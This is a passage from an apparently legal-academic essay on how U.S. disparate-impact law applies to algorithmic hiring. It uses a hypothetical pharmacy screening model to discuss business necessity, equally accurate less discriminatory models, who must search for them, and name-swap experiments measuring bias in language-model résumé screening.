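Suppose the study finds that high scorers make fewer errors, but mainly because the model favors people who live near a store, and nobody knows why those people make fewer errors. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued that a correlation with a legitimate target may be enough to satisfy the law, and that this made disparate impact a weak protection against such models. Developers build a model by searching for whatever correlates with the target, so an employer that picks a sensible target can nearly always produce a correlation.

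Pauline Kim replied in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that job-relatedness becomes an empty requirement if an employer can justify a model by the same correlation that produced it. She wanted employers to also show that flaws in the data or the model had not biased the results. The pharmacy, for example, would have to say whether its error records were equally complete in every neighborhood.

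Barocas and Selbst are closer to the wording of the precedents, because the guidelines the Court applied in *Albemarle* accepted a test that was "significantly correlated" with important elements of the work. But the Court also examined the ratings behind the company's correlations, the choice of jobs and the workers in the sample, which is much of what Kim asks for. A court that followed *Albemarle* closely would therefore accept an unexplained correlation only if the study behind it was sound.

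### Equally accurate models

If the chain proves business necessity, the plaintiff must show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. She may find one in another version of the same model, because two models can be equally accurate but misjudge different people.

Suppose each group contains 100 applicants, of whom 50 would do the job well.

| | Model 1: group A | Model 1: group B | Model 2: group A | Model 2: group B |
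|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers passed | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Unsuitable people passed | 20 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Total passed | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Mistakes | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Both models classify 160 of the 200 people correctly, an accuracy of 80%. Model 1 applies a looser standard to group A than to group B, which results in an impact ratio of 0.43. Model 2 passes both groups at the same rate.

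Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. It arises because developers make many choices that barely affect accuracy, such as which features to use, how to fill in missing data and which random number starts the training. They may also choose a different kind of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives the example of a linear model and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that reach similar accuracy in very different ways.

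Black and colleagues conclude that an equally accurate model with less adverse impact almost always exists. Laufer and colleagues work out when this is mathematically possible. They measure a model's utility as the share of good workers it passes minus λ times the share of unsuitable people it passes. The more an employer minds hiring unsuitable people, the higher it sets λ. A perfect model has a utility of 1.

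Suppose 30% of the pharmacy's applicants in group A and 21% of those in group B would really do the job well. Even a perfect model would then have an impact ratio of 0.70. To pass 30% of both groups, it would have to admit 180 unsuitable people from group B. There are 7,180 unsuitable applicants in all, so if λ is 1, this lowers the model's utility by 180 ÷ 7,180, or 0.025. The general formula for the highest utility possible with equal selection rates is:

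U* = 1 − min[n_A / n₊, λn_B / n₋] × (b_A − b_B)

Here n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and unsuitable applicants, and b_A and b_B are the shares of each group who would do well. For the pharmacy:

U* = 1 − min[8,000 / 2,820, 2,000 / 7,180] × 0.09 ≈ 0.975

A real model might pass 70% of the good workers and 14% of the unsuitable ones, for a utility of 0.56. Since that is far below 0.975, some way of sorting these 10,000 people would do at least as well without any gap. The chain therefore could not claim that accuracy requires a nine-point gap. But the calculation assumes that someone already knows who would do well, so it doesn't give the chain a model for new applicants.

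### Searching for a better model

Laufer and colleagues also tested a search that a company could carry out. They retrained models on random samples of the same data. From each batch of 100 versions, they picked the one with the smallest gap on a second set of data and checked it on a third. When the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, choosing a random forest this way reduced the gap by about one percentage point on average and slightly improved utility. Choosing a single decision tree this way reduced the gap by about 4.5 points, with no statistically significant loss of utility. On a smaller credit dataset, where the models had little disparity to begin with, the search did not significantly reduce the gap.

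Shrinking the pharmacy's gap by one point would raise its impact ratio only from 0.70 to 0.73, while shrinking it by 4.5 points would raise the ratio to 0.85. Neither dataset was about hiring, so these figures don't show what the chain would find. But they suggest that the better model may be only a little better, which makes "almost always exists" a much weaker claim than it sounds.

Upstart, which uses machine learning to decide on loans, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. As Black and colleagues recount, the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. It then tried every possible subset of the model's features, adjusted the training settings, and found several models with smaller racial gaps in approval rates whose performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original's. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's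 approach, saying it would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The two sides never agreed on how close a model's performance had to be to the original's to count as equal.

That dispute would probably arise in the pharmacy case too. Suppose technicians chosen by the original model make 1.90 errors per 1,000 prescriptions, give or take 0.10, and those chosen by the plaintiff's alternative are expected to make 1.95. The monitor's reasoning implies that the two models perform equally well. The chain would answer that more errors mean more patients with the wrong medicine. It would be better to ask whether the chain itself treats such differences as important. If it replaced its last model without worrying about a change of 0.05, it has little basis for calling the same difference decisive now.

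A plaintiff can also make an alternative look better than it is. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that passes exactly the good workers in the company's old data and everyone in the new data. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap in pass rates between groups on the new data, but it is useless for hiring. A complex neural network can memorize old data less obviously. Developers normally catch this by testing a model on data not used to build it, but by the time of a lawsuit both sides may have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a court should ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on future applicants. A plaintiff will be more convincing if she proposes a simple change to the employer's own model.

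Statisticians are also developing formal tests of whether an alternative exists. The test in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that none does and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. If they don't, an employer still hasn't proved that no alternative exists, because the sample may be too small to reveal a better model.

### Who must search

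Title VII requires the plaintiff to demonstrate a less discriminatory alternative. This is hard to do for software, because she needs the applicants' data, the training code and someone who can use them. The Upstart monitor had the company's cooperation and still took most of two years, and by then Upstart had changed its model.

Black and colleagues, who include Barocas and Kim, would therefore make the employer search for alternatives first. They argue that a model isn't "necessary" if the employer could, with reasonable effort, have found an equally accurate one with less adverse impact. On their proposal, the pharmacy would have to show at the second step that it had compared its models' gaps during development, and explain why it stopped looking. Measuring the gap while tuning a model takes little extra work, since developers already compare many versions for accuracy. They would expect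 more effort where the gap is larger.

The proposal that employers should have a general duty to search for alternatives has some support in case law. After *Robinson v. Lorillard* in 1971, several appeals courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed, and the Eighth Circuit still treated this as part of the employer's burden in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006). But *Albemarle* and then the 1991 Act made alternatives the plaintiff's burden at a separate step, which would be much less important if employers already had a duty to search. The proposal is sensible policy for software, but it goes beyond what most courts now require. A prudent employer would still search before using the model on anyone, because that is when *Ricci* leaves it the most freedom to choose.

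### When an employer refuses

The plaintiff must also show that the chain "refuses" to adopt her alternative. Under the First Circuit's approach in the Boston case, if her expert first describes a better model in June, it may help people rejected after that but not someone rejected in January.

A better model in the chain's own files would be stronger evidence, because the chain could have used it from the start. But Laufer and colleagues found that the random forest with the smallest gap on one set of data had the smallest gap on new data only about 37% of the time. A company that searches honestly will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, so a court should ask what the company's data showed when it chose. Once applicants' results show that another version has a smaller gap, however, continuing to use the old one looks much more like a refusal to adopt the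 alternative.

She must prove that her alternative would narrow the gap. Kayatta explained that this doesn't always take a new statistical study. If an employer chose people by height, for example, switching to a coin flip would obviously reduce the effect on women. The Boston officers could rely on similar logic, because follow-up urine tests would clear some Black officers whom the hair test had wrongly identified as drug users. The pharmacy plaintiff might propose that recruiters read every résumé scoring from 60 to 69. This could only add people, but it might add more from group A, so she would need figures.

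### Experiments on language models

Some employers use a general-purpose language model to read résumés instead of training their own. A plaintiff might cite experiments in which researchers give such models candidates who are identical except for their names.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest recent study, tested 14 models on about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. For each job, it used four pairs of candidates who differed only in having a typically Black or typically white name, 24,024 pairs in all. It told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to giving a candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. It gave both candidates the same answer in the rest, so the gap in interview rates was (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage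 points in favor of white names.

None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names. Nine favored Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, though two of those results were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. In a similar comparison by sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models favored women, one by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. They may be right, but only one of their models dates from 2023.

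In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a bias against women in a different task, estimating salaries. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups, with the same education, skills and work history. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once when asked to act as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. All five gave men higher average estimates in both roles, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Differences by race were less consistent.

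Much of that gap came from wording. The male versions described a candidate with words such as "decisive", and the female versions used words such as "empathetic". When the researchers used the same descriptions in both versions of 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate significantly in three of four models acting as a recruiter. The effect was significant in only one of four models acting as a senior expert. A model might therefore invite women to interviews more often and still suggest paying them less.

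The 2025 experiments that Keita and colleagues summarize also had mixed results. In one, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. In another, by Karvonen and Marks, adding realistic details about the employer produced gaps of up to 12 points in favor of Black and female candidates, and simple instructions to avoid bias did not remove them. The result seems to depend heavily on the model, the prompt and the task, so none of these figures can replace a test of the pharmacy's own system.

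The effect on the impact ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A gap of 2.12 percentage points in pass rates gives a ratio of 0.93 if 30% of the favored group passes, but only 0.47 if 4% does.

More importantly, these experiments measure the effect of a name or another signal of identity when the candidates are otherwise identical. In disparate-impact cases, courts compare outcomes for real applicants, whose schools, addresses and careers differ. The pharmacy's model could give both candidates in every matched pair the same score and still pass 30% of group A and 21% of group B because it penalizes gaps in employment. Equal scores in the experiment would therefore not refute the plaintiff's evidence of adverse impact.

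The plaintiff could still use the method on the pharmacy's own system. Her expert would take the résumés the chain received, change only the names, and run them with the chain's prompt, model version and cut-off. If many results changed, the chain would have trouble calling the score job-related, since a name is no evidence of how well someone fills prescriptions. She might also have a disparate treatment claim, but she would have to persuade a court that a model's response to a name can count as intentional discrimination by the employer even though no one chose that response.
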